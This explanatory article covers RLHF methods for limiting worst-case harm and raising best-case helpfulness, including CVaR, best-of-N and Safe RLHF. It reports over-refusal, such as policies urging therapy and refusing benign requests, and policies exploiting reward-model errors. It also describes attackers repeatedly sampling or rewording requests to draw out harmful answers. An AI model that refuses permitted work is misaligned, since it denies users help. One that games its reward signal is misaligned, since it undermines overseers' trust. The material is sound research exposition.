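# Training one language model for its worst harms and its best answers at the same time

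## What the two tails are and why a developer might want both

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use RLHF to turn it into a useful assistant that does not help anyone do harm. They usually judge the result by averages, such as the mean helpfulness score over many responses or the share of responses that graders find harmless. These averages can look fine even when a few responses are terrible, and a few superb responses barely raise them.

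A developer may care about the two ends of the distribution, its tails, as well as the middle. The developer wants even the most harmful responses, in the lower tail of harmlessness, to be mild, and the most helpful ones, in the upper tail of helpfulness, to be very good. One trained model has to meet both goals because the same weights produce every response.

### How RLHF works

RLHF starts with a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well, called the reference policy. Training changes a copy of this model, called the policy. A policy assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model answers by drawing one sample from this distribution, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

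Human judgments come next. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which maps a prompt and a response to a number. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described how Anthropic did this. In their setup the scores $r$ of two responses A and B predict how often people will prefer A:

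$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

A one-point lead means that people should choose A about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%.

A separate model can score harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank the same pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and label each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and labels. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so harmful responses should score above zero and safe ones below. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other gives a complete, well-organized answer, so it gets both a higher reward and a higher cost.

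Then the policy itself changes. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that responses with better scores than expected become more likely and the others less likely. Bai and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which keeps each adjustment small. The score also carries a deduction, the KL penalty:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

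The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

A developer penalizes the policy for diverging from the model it started as because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and it is most reliable on text like its training data. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, then training policies against one reward model and grading them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting the first model's errors. Their penalty was small, with $\beta = 0.001$. The divergence was typically below 100 nats,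 which kept the deduction under a tenth of a point, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Everything in this procedure aims at a mean. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training models to carry out real-world tasks safely, describes mean reward as still the target of mainstream algorithms. Even an explicit limit on harm tends to become a limit on average harm. Dai and colleagues began by requiring every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they constrained the expected cost instead.

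### Two policies with the same averages

Suppose two policies each write 1,000 responses. With policy A, 990 responses have a cost of −4 and ten have a cost of +6, while every reward is 2. With policy B, every response has a cost of −3.9, and the rewards are 1 for half the responses and 3 for the other half. Both policies have a mean cost of −3.9 and a mean reward of 2, so comparing the means would miss both A's ten high-cost responses and the half of B's responses with a reward of 3.

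| | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 1% | Mean reward | Expected best reward in four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −3.9 | +6 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy B | −3.9 | −3.9 | 2 | 2.875 |

Standard RLHF gives no reason to prefer B, even though B never writes anything harmful and gives better answers to anyone who can pick among several. Higher cost scores mean more harm, so the lower tail of harmlessness is the upper tail of cost. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the standard objective with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes, shown here in the second column. The last column is an example of best-of-N, the highest-scoring of N responses.

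A developer needs every response to be tolerable on the harm scale, but one good response among several can be enough on the help scale. Someone who gets a dull answer can ask again, and a programmer can test ten candidate functions and keep the one that works, so they lose only a little time on weak responses. Nobody can take back a harmful response once someone has acted on it. Asking again also helps a person who wants dangerous instructions, who may need only one success in a hundred attempts. Rare failures also add up, since a failure that happens once in 100,000 responses happens about 10,000 times in a billion.

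### How the problem first appeared

Bai and colleagues ran into the conflict between the two goals while training a model with 52 billion parameters. They had collected two datasets. For one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so the helpfulness conversations improved as they went on and the red-teaming conversations got worse. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones, and later batches added 74,000 and 2,000, respectively. They trained a single reward model on both kinds of comparison, treating the more harmful response as the worse one.

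Early in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They advised users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues traced this to over-optimization for harmlessness and under-optimization for helpfulness. They compared a policy's scores during training with those of the responses in the two datasets. On helpfulness prompts, the policy scored within the ordinary range of the data. On red-teaming prompts, its score had risen into the upper tail, almost beyond anything the crowdworkers had compared. They expected such a model to be very hard to provoke and not very useful.

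They attribute this to how easy it is to refuse. To score well on a red-teaming prompt, a model probably needs only to recognize a harmful request and reply with something like "I can't answer that." Helping someone takes far more skill, so a model learns to refuse first. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because if refusing counts as the least harmful behavior, there is no better response for the model to learn.

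The red-teaming data made the problem worse because workers always picked the more harmful response, so the later turns of each conversation contained no example of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply would look like. Bai and colleagues wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. They proposed collecting new data in which workers choose the best response. An early attempt to have workers pick the less harmful response had confused some of them, because they had to do this while also provoking harmful behavior. In the meantime, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF, which partly solved the problem.

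Some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness would probably remain even with better data. Reward models trained on only one of the two datasets did much worse than chance on the other. The trade-off was smaller in larger reward models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in their largest. They concluded that the tension is real and that caution may reduce performance somewhat at the margin.

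These findings are about average scores. The paper's discussion of limitations says the work focused on average-case behavior and names eliminating bad behavior "even in the worst case" as a clear next step. A footnote says there was no good reason to use the reward model's score directly as the training reward, and that it might be better to penalize bad behavior more strongly to improve the worst outputs. The discussion returns to this idea of distorting the scores so that they discourage bad behavior more than they reward good behavior. That would help the lower tail of harmlessness but could easily hurt the upper tail of helpfulness.

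The upper tail also comes up in the paper's experiment on code. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of responses a model gives, which could hurt a user who tries many times. Bai and colleagues therefore measured how often at least one of $k$ attempts at a Python problem passed its tests, for $k$ up to 100. RLHF raised the success rate modestly at every $k$, but a well-chosen prompt for the original code model did slightly better.

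### What became of the refusals

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is still a problem. A stock example, used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a program. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn innocent phrases in those requests as cues to refuse. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats exaggerated refusal as a known side effect of stronger safety training.

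*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to stop rewarding bare refusals. The reward is $r = h \cdot s$, the product of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, each between 0 and 1. The safety score falls with the severity of a violation. The helpfulness score gives credit for a direct answer, and also for a refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative.

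GPT-5 was trained with this method, and the results suggest that training can change how bad a model's failures are as well as how many there are. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for the earlier o3. But those two models differ in many ways besides safety training. When human reviewers compared two models that differed only in safety training, they gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer responses from the model trained with the new method than from the refusal-trained model. They also found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons, compared with 30% for the refusal-trained model.

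The formula still has a gap in how it treats the lower tail of harmlessness. It gives catastrophic and useless answers the same reward of zero, so an algorithm that maximizes the mean of this reward discourages both equally.

### The case for staying with averages

A developer could reasonably ignore both tails. Most chat assistant users read one answer, and its expected quality is the mean. A user who never asks twice gets a reward of 1 from policy B half the time, and may well prefer policy A, which always gives 2. The best answer matters when something can pick it out, such as a test suite for code or a reward model that ranks candidates before the user sees any. Bai and colleagues used a reward model this way in part of their data collection, most often with 16 candidates.

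Averages are also easier to estimate than tails. In a sample of 1,000 responses, all 1,000 count toward the mean, but only ten count toward the average of the worst 1%. If scores within the tail varied as much as scores overall, the error in the tail estimate would be about ten times as large. Training is affected by the same scarcity. If an algorithm samples 16 responses to each prompt, a one-in-a-thousand failure will appear in fewer than 2% of the groups, and the other groups will contain no example of it to train against. At the upper end, training relies on the reward model to rank the best responses, where its rankings are least accurate. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with human choices 74% of the time on their first batch of helpfulness data, but only 67% of the time on the batch with the best responses.

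The share of a model's responses that are harmless can approach 100% while its worst response stays as bad as ever, because the measure counts a mild lapse and a disastrous one alike. That share is already high. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of rule-breaking requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* describes the test as saturated. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests.

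Developers can also catch harmful outputs with filters outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes extra safeguards for biology and cyberattacks. The company temporarily gave the cyber safeguards a wider margin while it worked to reduce false positives, so filters can cause over-refusal even if training has reduced it in the model.

These objections are stronger against training for the best answers than against training to make failures milder. If each user reads only one answer, a developer loses little by ignoring the best of sixteen answers. Severe harm is hard to measure and train against because it is rare, but a model with enough users will still produce it.

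## Writing the two goals as measures on score distributions

To train or test for either goal, a developer has to reduce a distribution of scores to one number. The developer usually sorts the policy's scores from lowest to highest, then takes a weighted average in which each score's weight depends only on its rank. Equal weights give the mean. Extra weight on the highest costs measures the worst harm, and extra weight on the highest rewards measures the best help.

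### Quantiles and weights

Let $Z$ be the score of a random response, either a cost or a reward, and let $F(z)$ be the probability that $Z$ is at most $z$. The quantile function turns this around. For a fraction $u$, it gives the lowest score that at least that fraction of responses does not exceed:

$$Q(u) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge u\}, \qquad 0 < u < 1$$

If nine of ten responses have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 10, then $Q(u)$ is 0 up to $u = 0.9$ and 10 beyond it. The measures below all have the form

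$$M_w(Z) = \int_0^1 w(u)\,Q(u)\,du, \qquad \int_0^1 w(u)\,du = 1$$

and they differ only in the weight function $w$.

| Measure | Applied to | Weight $w(u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | any score | $1$ |
| Single quantile | cost | everything at the point $u = 1-\alpha$ |
| CVaR, the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ | cost | $1/\alpha$ for $u > 1-\alpha$, otherwise $0$ |
| Best-of-N | reward | $N u^{N-1}$ |
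| Worst-of-N | harmlessness | $N(1-u)^{N-1}$ |

Harmlessness here is the negative of cost. The worst of N responses therefore has the highest cost, so the worst-of-N weight becomes $N u^{N-1}$ on the cost scale.

Researchers in finance call a measure of risk coherent if it has four properties. Raising the cost of every outcome should never lower the risk, adding a fixed amount to every cost should add that amount to the risk, and doubling every cost should double the risk. The risk of two costs added together should also never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative, add up to one, and never shrink as outcomes get worse. Such an average is called a spectral risk measure. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond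 Expectation*, applied spectral risk measures to the cost scores of language models.

Best-of-N on rewards breaks the last of Acerbi's rules on purpose. It measures opportunity, so the weight grows as outcomes get better.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

A developer could cap a quantile, for example by requiring that 99% of responses have a cost of 0 or less, but this puts no limit on the costs of the other 1%. Suppose two policies each give a cost of 0 in 99.5% of responses, and in the remaining 0.5% one gives a cost of 6 and the other a cost of 60. Both have a 99% quantile of 0, because the quantile marks where the tail begins and does not depend on how large the costs beyond that point are. Acerbi compares relying on it to the attitude of an investor who worries about the threshold of the worst losses and neglects the losses themselves.

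Checking a quantile for each type of harm separately can also miss harm that appears in the total. Suppose a response's total harm score is the sum of a privacy score and a toxicity score. Each is 10 in 8% of responses and 0 otherwise, and no response scores 10 on both. The 90% quantile of each score is 0, but the total is 10 in 16% of responses, so its 90% quantile is 10.

CVaR averages over the whole tail:

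$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q_C(u)\,du$$

In the first example, the worst 1% of responses has an average cost of 3 under one policy and 30 under the other. In the second, the worst-10% CVaR is 8 for each category and 10 for the total, which is below the maximum of 16 that coherence allows. CVaR also separates policies with equal means. Nine costs of 0 and one of 10 have the same mean as ten costs of 1, but the worst 10% averages 10 for the first set and 1 for the second. The gap depends on the tail share $\alpha$. At 50% the averages are 2 and 1, and at 100% CVaR equals the mean.

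For a sample of 1,000 responses and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the estimate is the average of the ten highest costs. If $\alpha$ times the sample size is not a whole number, the last response in the tail gets only partial weight.

Many papers write CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the quantile. This shortcut agrees with the integral when scores vary continuously, but Acerbi points out that it can be wrong when many scores are equal. Suppose 95% of costs are 0, 5% are 10, and $\alpha$ is 10%. The 90% quantile is 0 and every cost is at or above it, so the shortcut gives the overall mean of 0.5, while the integral gives 5. Ties are common in safety tests. For example, the harm judge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) had only five possible scores. Acerbi kept the name CVaR for the shortcut and called the integral expected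 shortfall, but *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* later extended CVaR to distributions with discrete jumps, partly because finite samples always produce them.

Papers also differ in whether the number given with CVaR is the tail's share of the distribution or the level where the tail starts. Chittepu and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the level where the tail starts, so their CVaR at 0.99 is the CVaR at 0.01 here.

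CVaR has a second form that needs no sorting, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived for investment portfolios:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]\right\}, \qquad (x)_+ = \max(x, 0)$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold, and the expectation counts only the part of each cost above it. Raising $\eta$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by $P(C > \eta)/\alpha$ times as much. The total therefore falls as long as more than a share $\alpha$ of costs lies above the threshold, and rises once less than that share does. The minimum is at the quantile, where the expression equals the threshold plus the average excess within the tail.

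With nine costs of 0, one of 10 and an $\alpha$ of 20%, a threshold of 0 gives $0 + (0.1 \times 10)/0.2 = 5$. A threshold of 4 gives 7 and a threshold of −1 gives 9. The minimum of 5 matches the average of the two highest costs, 10 and 0.

Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that one can minimize over the threshold and the portfolio at the same time, so some algorithms that train policies on CVaR learn the threshold along with the policy. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* uses the corresponding formula for rewards, where the tail is at the bottom: the maximum over $\eta$ of $\eta - \mathbb{E}[(\eta - Z)_+]/\alpha$.

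Fixing the threshold at zero gives a simpler measure, the average of the positive part of cost over all responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) requires this average to be zero, which rules out "safety compensation", where very safe responses make up for harmful ones. Policy A, with ten costs of +6 among 1,000, has a mean cost of −3.9, so it passes a limit of zero on mean cost, but it fails the stricter test because its positive part averages 0.06. A policy with sixty costs of +1 among 1,000 and no other positive costs would also average 0.06. CVaR at 1% is 6 for the ten severe failures and 1 for the sixty mild ones, so it suits a developer who cares more about how bad the worst responses are than about how many are bad.

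### The best and worst of several responses

The weight for best-of-N follows from a short calculation. The highest of N independent scores falls in the bottom fraction $u$ of the distribution only if all N scores do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density $N u^{N-1}$, so the expected best reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R_1,\dots,R_N)\big] = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} Q_R(u)\,du$$

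The same argument applied to the lowest score gives $N(1-u)^{N-1}$. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) states both results for language models. Best-of-N sampling multiplies the probability of each response by $N u^{N-1}$, where $u$ is its rank, from 0 to 1, among the policy's responses to that prompt. With N = 4, a response near the top becomes almost four times as likely, and a median response becomes half as likely. The result assumes that no two responses have the same score.

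Taking the best of several samples can reverse the ranking of two policies by mean reward. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while another always earns 2. The first has the lower mean, 1. With four samples, it gets at least one 10 with probability $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.344$, so its best-of-4 value is 3.44, higher than the second policy's 2. With two samples the second policy is still slightly ahead, 2 against 1.9, but the first is ahead from three samples on.

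The same arithmetic applies to cost over repeated use. If a harm has probability $p$ per response, it appears at least once in N responses with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. A table of risk measures in *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning* (2024) lists this formula as the function that defines the expected maximum of N draws. For every cost level, the function replaces the chance that one response exceeds the level with the chance that at least one of N does.

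A harm that occurs once in 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws, and a 95% chance in about 3,000. The expected number of occurrences in 1,000 draws is one, but sometimes there are two or three and sometimes none. In a footnote about a million daily queries and a one-in-a-million harm, Angell and colleagues treat the expected number and the probability of at least one occurrence as equal, but the chance of a harmful output on a given day is again 63%.

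*On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR* (2017) proves that worst-of-N on cost is a coherent risk measure. The main step is that, when cost is the sum of two components, the highest total among N responses cannot exceed the sum of the components' highest values.

Best-of-N and CVaR are similar measures. A CVaR with $\alpha = 1/N$ puts all its weight on the top $1/N$ of scores. Best-of-N puts about 63 to 68% of its weight there for N of four or more and spreads the rest over lower scores, so it never exceeds the average of the top $1/N$. Unlike this CVaR, best-of-N also responds to improvements in the middle of the distribution.

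How much these measures add to the mean and standard deviation depends on the shape of the distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if losses follow a normal distribution, the quantile and CVaR are both the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. For the worst 1%, the multiples are 2.33 and 2.67, so a developer who knew the mean and standard deviation would learn nothing more from CVaR. Best-of-N also grows slowly for normal scores, with the expected best score rising from 1.77 standard deviations above the mean at N = 16 to only 2.51 at N = 100. Costs from a safety-trained model are probably far from normal, with a large cluster of safe responses and a few failures far from it. The mean and standard deviation would then give little information about the tail.

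### Which randomness the tail covers

The score of a response is random both because different users send different prompts and because the policy can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues complain that most safety evaluations vary the prompts but draw only one or a few responses to each.

Five safety-trained models each received 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and on more after that.

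A tail measure can treat the two kinds of randomness in three ways. Write $X$ for the prompt and $C$ for the cost of the response:

$$\text{pooled: } \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \qquad \text{per prompt: } \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C \mid X)\big] \qquad \text{over prompts: } \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid X]\big)$$

The pooled version, used by Chittepu and colleagues, combines all responses to all prompts and takes the worst of them. The per-prompt version, used as the objective in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, finds a tail among the responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. The version over prompts gives each prompt a single score, then finds the worst prompts. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harms in language models, uses a combined risk score for each prompt and averages the worst 5%. All three papers call their measure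 "CVaR", so readers can tell the versions apart only by the formulas.

The choice of measure can determine which failures count. Suppose users send 100 prompts equally often. On one hard prompt, every response has a cost of 8. On each of the other 99, 1% of responses have a cost of 5 and the rest have a cost of −4. The table shows the three measures for $\alpha$ = 1%, and how they change if the developer fixes one of the two problems.

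| | Pooled | Per prompt | Over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 8 | 5.03 | 8 |
| Hard prompt now like the others | 5 | 5 | −3.91 |
| No more rare failures on the 99 prompts | 8 | −3.88 | 8 |

The hard prompt supplies exactly 1% of all responses, so it fills the pooled tail by itself. Removing every failure on the other 99 prompts leaves the pooled measure at 8, although those failures made up almost half of the harmful responses. The per-prompt measure drops sharply when those failures are removed but barely changes when the failures on the hard prompt are. The cost model's mistakes can also fill a pooled tail. If the hard prompt were a harmless question that the cost model scores as dangerous, training on the pooled tail would mostly teach the policy to refuse it.

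Pooling assumes that scores mean the same thing on every prompt, which is often untrue of rewards. A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all its scores for one prompt would not change its predictions. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons and found that the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt. The upper tail of pooled rewards could therefore consist of responses to easy questions, or to prompts that happen to get high scores. The helpfulness goal should use the per-prompt version, because anyone who picks the best of several answers is comparing answers to the same question. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) defines best-of-N performance this way, as the expected best reward for each prompt, averaged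 over prompts.

Costs are easier to pool if the cost model has a common zero point, like the one Dai and colleagues set with safety labels. Which version to use for harm depends on how the failures reach people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a given prompt produces a given bad behavior. It distinguishes three quantities: the highest such probability among the prompts in a deployment, the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a set threshold, and the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers every prompt once.

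Two policies can both fail once in 1,000 responses overall but distribute those failures differently. Under the first, every prompt has a failure rate of one in 1,000. Under the second, one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. If the model answers 1,000 randomly chosen prompts once each, both policies produce at least one failure with probability 63%. If someone instead sends the same prompt 1,000 times, the first policy gives them at least one harmful response with probability 63%, whatever the prompt. Under the second, repetition doesn't help, and they get a harmful response only if they have found one of the prompts that always fail.

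Someone who wants dangerous help can both reword the request and repeat it. To measure that risk, we would compute the worst-of-N cost for each prompt and then look at the worst prompts, since an average over prompts would understate it. The boundary between prompts is also blurry. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without adversarial intent could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low failure rate on one wording is weak evidence about the request in general.

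### Choosing α and N for a deployment

No formula gives the right tail share. Acerbi found that there is no natural choice among the coherent weightings in financial theory, and that the weights express an investor's own attitude to risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* makes the same point about language models and suggests small values of $\alpha$ for medical advice, legal help and disaster management, and larger ones for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes answers duller. A developer can still narrow the choice by considering how often people will use the model, who selects among its answers and how severe the harm could be.

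The more prompts a model receives, the smaller $\alpha$ needs to be. Among $n$ random prompts, about one belongs to the riskiest $1/n$, so Jones and colleagues use the 99th percentile of risk to predict the worst of 100 prompts and the 99.99th percentile for the worst of 10,000. If $\alpha$ is much larger than the rate of a harm, CVaR averages that harm with many harmless responses. For example, if a response with a cost of 10 occurs once in a million and all others cost 0, CVaR is 0.001 at an $\alpha$ of 1% and 10 at an $\alpha$ of one in a million. A developer who tracks only the worst 1% would not notice that harm.

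Yet such a failure would almost never appear during training. The practical choice is to train with the smallest $\alpha$ whose tail still contains enough examples in each round of updates, and to check separately for rarer failures before release. The developer could also include several tail shares in one objective, because any weighted average of coherent measures is coherent. For example, an objective with half its weight on the mean and half on the worst 1% still counts ordinary responses that CVaR alone would ignore.

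Severity enters mainly through the cost score, but the usual cost models measure it poorly. Because these models learn from comparisons, their scores reflect how often people call one response more harmful than another, not how much damage either does. A catastrophic answer might score only slightly above a rude one if people nearly always agree that both are harmful, and CVaR would then understate the difference. Reducing $\alpha$ does not fix this, because $\alpha$ controls only which responses are included in the average. For irreversible harm, a developer may do better to set the cost by hand or limit the probability directly.

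For helpfulness, N is the number of candidates that a test suite, reward model or other selector compares, or 1 if users see a single response. N may be 16 even if training is limited to a few responses per prompt, a mismatch that Li and colleagues try to overcome. The selector also has to be reliable. Suppose it picks the best of four answers with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random. The policy that scores 10 a tenth of the time then has an expected reward of $1 + 2.44q$, which exceeds the steady policy's 2 only if $q$ is above 41%.

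One model often serves both kinds of use, and the weights can reflect the mix. If 80% of requests get a single answer and 20% get the best of 16, the weight function is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 16u^{15}$. The erratic policy then has a value of 2.43 and beats the steady one, although nine out of ten people who see a single answer get nothing useful. A developer who finds that unacceptable should add a minimum for single answers.

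For harm, N is the number of attempts an attacker can make before the provider intervenes, because the attacker keeps the most harmful response. Balashankar and colleagues model this with worst-of-N. Suspending an account after a few suspicious requests lowers N, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

Selection for helpfulness can also increase harm. In Dai and colleagues' example about the serial killer, the harmful response also got the higher reward. If 1% of responses to a prompt are harmful and those always have the highest reward, choosing the highest-reward response out of 16 returns a harmful one 15% of the time. A developer who uses best-of-N at deployment should therefore compute the tail of cost on the responses selected for users.

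## Limiting average harm while raising helpfulness

The simplest way to train for both goals at once is to subtract a weighted cost $C$ from the reward $R$. The developer picks a weight $\nu$ and trains the policy to maximize the mean of $R - \nu C$, with the usual KL penalty, so $\nu$ units of reward offset one unit of cost. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, scored responses for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, each with a weight of 1. They warn that a policy may trade one objective for another if the weights are wrong. They would have raised the safety weight and trained further if a final check on sensitive prompts had found glaring failures.

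The right weight is hard to know in advance. The reward and cost models learn from separate comparisons, so a point on one scale has no fixed value on the other, and a small change in the weight can have a large effect. For a given weight, the best policy under the KL penalty is

$$\pi_\nu(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \nu c(x,y))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to answer or refuse a risky request. The answer earns 3 points more reward than the refusal, but its cost is +6 and the refusal's is −4. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 0.25 on cost, the best policy answers 99.3% of the time. With a weight of 0.35, it answers 0.7% of the time. This switch happens at different weights for different prompts, so the shift is more gradual over a whole training set, but the developer still has to find a suitable weight by trial.

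Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better, but still did worse than the team's own method, Safe RLHF.

In Safe RLHF, a form of constrained RLHF, the developer sets a limit on average harm, and training finds the weight that trades harm off against helpfulness. In the example, a limit of 0 on mean cost lets the policy answer 40% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.304. If the policy could be any distribution over responses, a weighted sum with that weight would give the same result, so the constraint only automates the search for the weight. Fixed weights may therefore have done worse because the best weight lay between the seven values tried, or because it helps to adjust the weight as the policy changes.

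### Safe RLHF step by step

Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time when ranking helpfulness and 66.5% when ranking harmlessness, compared with 61.7% when giving a single overall preference. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

The cost model treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a cost of 0, on the border between safe and harmful. It therefore assumes that people label a response with cost $c$ as harmful with probability $1/(1+e^{-c})$, or about 88% of the time if $c$ is 2. In the first round, the cost had the correct sign (positive for harmful, negative for safe) for 95.6% of test responses, but in the next two rounds it was correct for only about 85%.

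Let $J_R$ be the policy's mean reward and $J_C$ the amount by which its mean cost exceeds the limit. The developer wants the highest $J_R$ for which $J_C \le 0$. The Lagrangian method turns this into a contest between the policy and a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\, J_R(\pi) - \lambda\, J_C(\pi) \,\big]$$

If the policy's mean cost exceeds the limit, increasing $\lambda$ can lower the expression without bound, so the policy has to come back within the limit. If the mean cost is below the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ and the penalty disappears. At the solution, either $\lambda$ is 0 or the mean cost equals the limit.

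Training alternates between the two. Proximal policy optimization first adjusts the policy to raise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Dividing this objective by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier. The multiplier then changes according to a moving average of the cost:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, e^{\,\kappa \lambda J_C}$$

The exponential keeps $\lambda$ positive, and $\kappa$ sets the step size. In the first round, the limit was 0, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\kappa$ was 0.01. If the mean cost is 5, $\lambda$ rises to $e^{0.05} = 1.051$, and cost's share of the objective, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, rises from 50% to 51.2%. If the mean cost then drops to −5, $\lambda$ falls to 0.997.

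The later rounds had a limit of −3, so even a mean cost of −1 violated it by 2 points. With the second round's starting $\lambda$ of 0.5 and step size of 0.04, that violation raises $\lambda$ to 0.520.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a chat model made by training Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instruction examples, and ran the whole procedure three times. Human evaluators rated the final model, Beaver-v3, 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 above it for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. The share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

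These gains come from the whole procedure, including new data in every round. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. The comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the multiplier's own effect, although its judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.

### When the policy and the multiplier chase each other

The multiplier reacts only after the cost has changed. It rises as long as the mean cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the policy gets back within the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, and the multiplier falls until the cost climbs over the limit again. On a chart of the training run, the cost and the multiplier form two waves, with the multiplier trailing. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) lists unstable oscillation and weak constraint satisfaction as common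 problems of Lagrangian and penalty methods.

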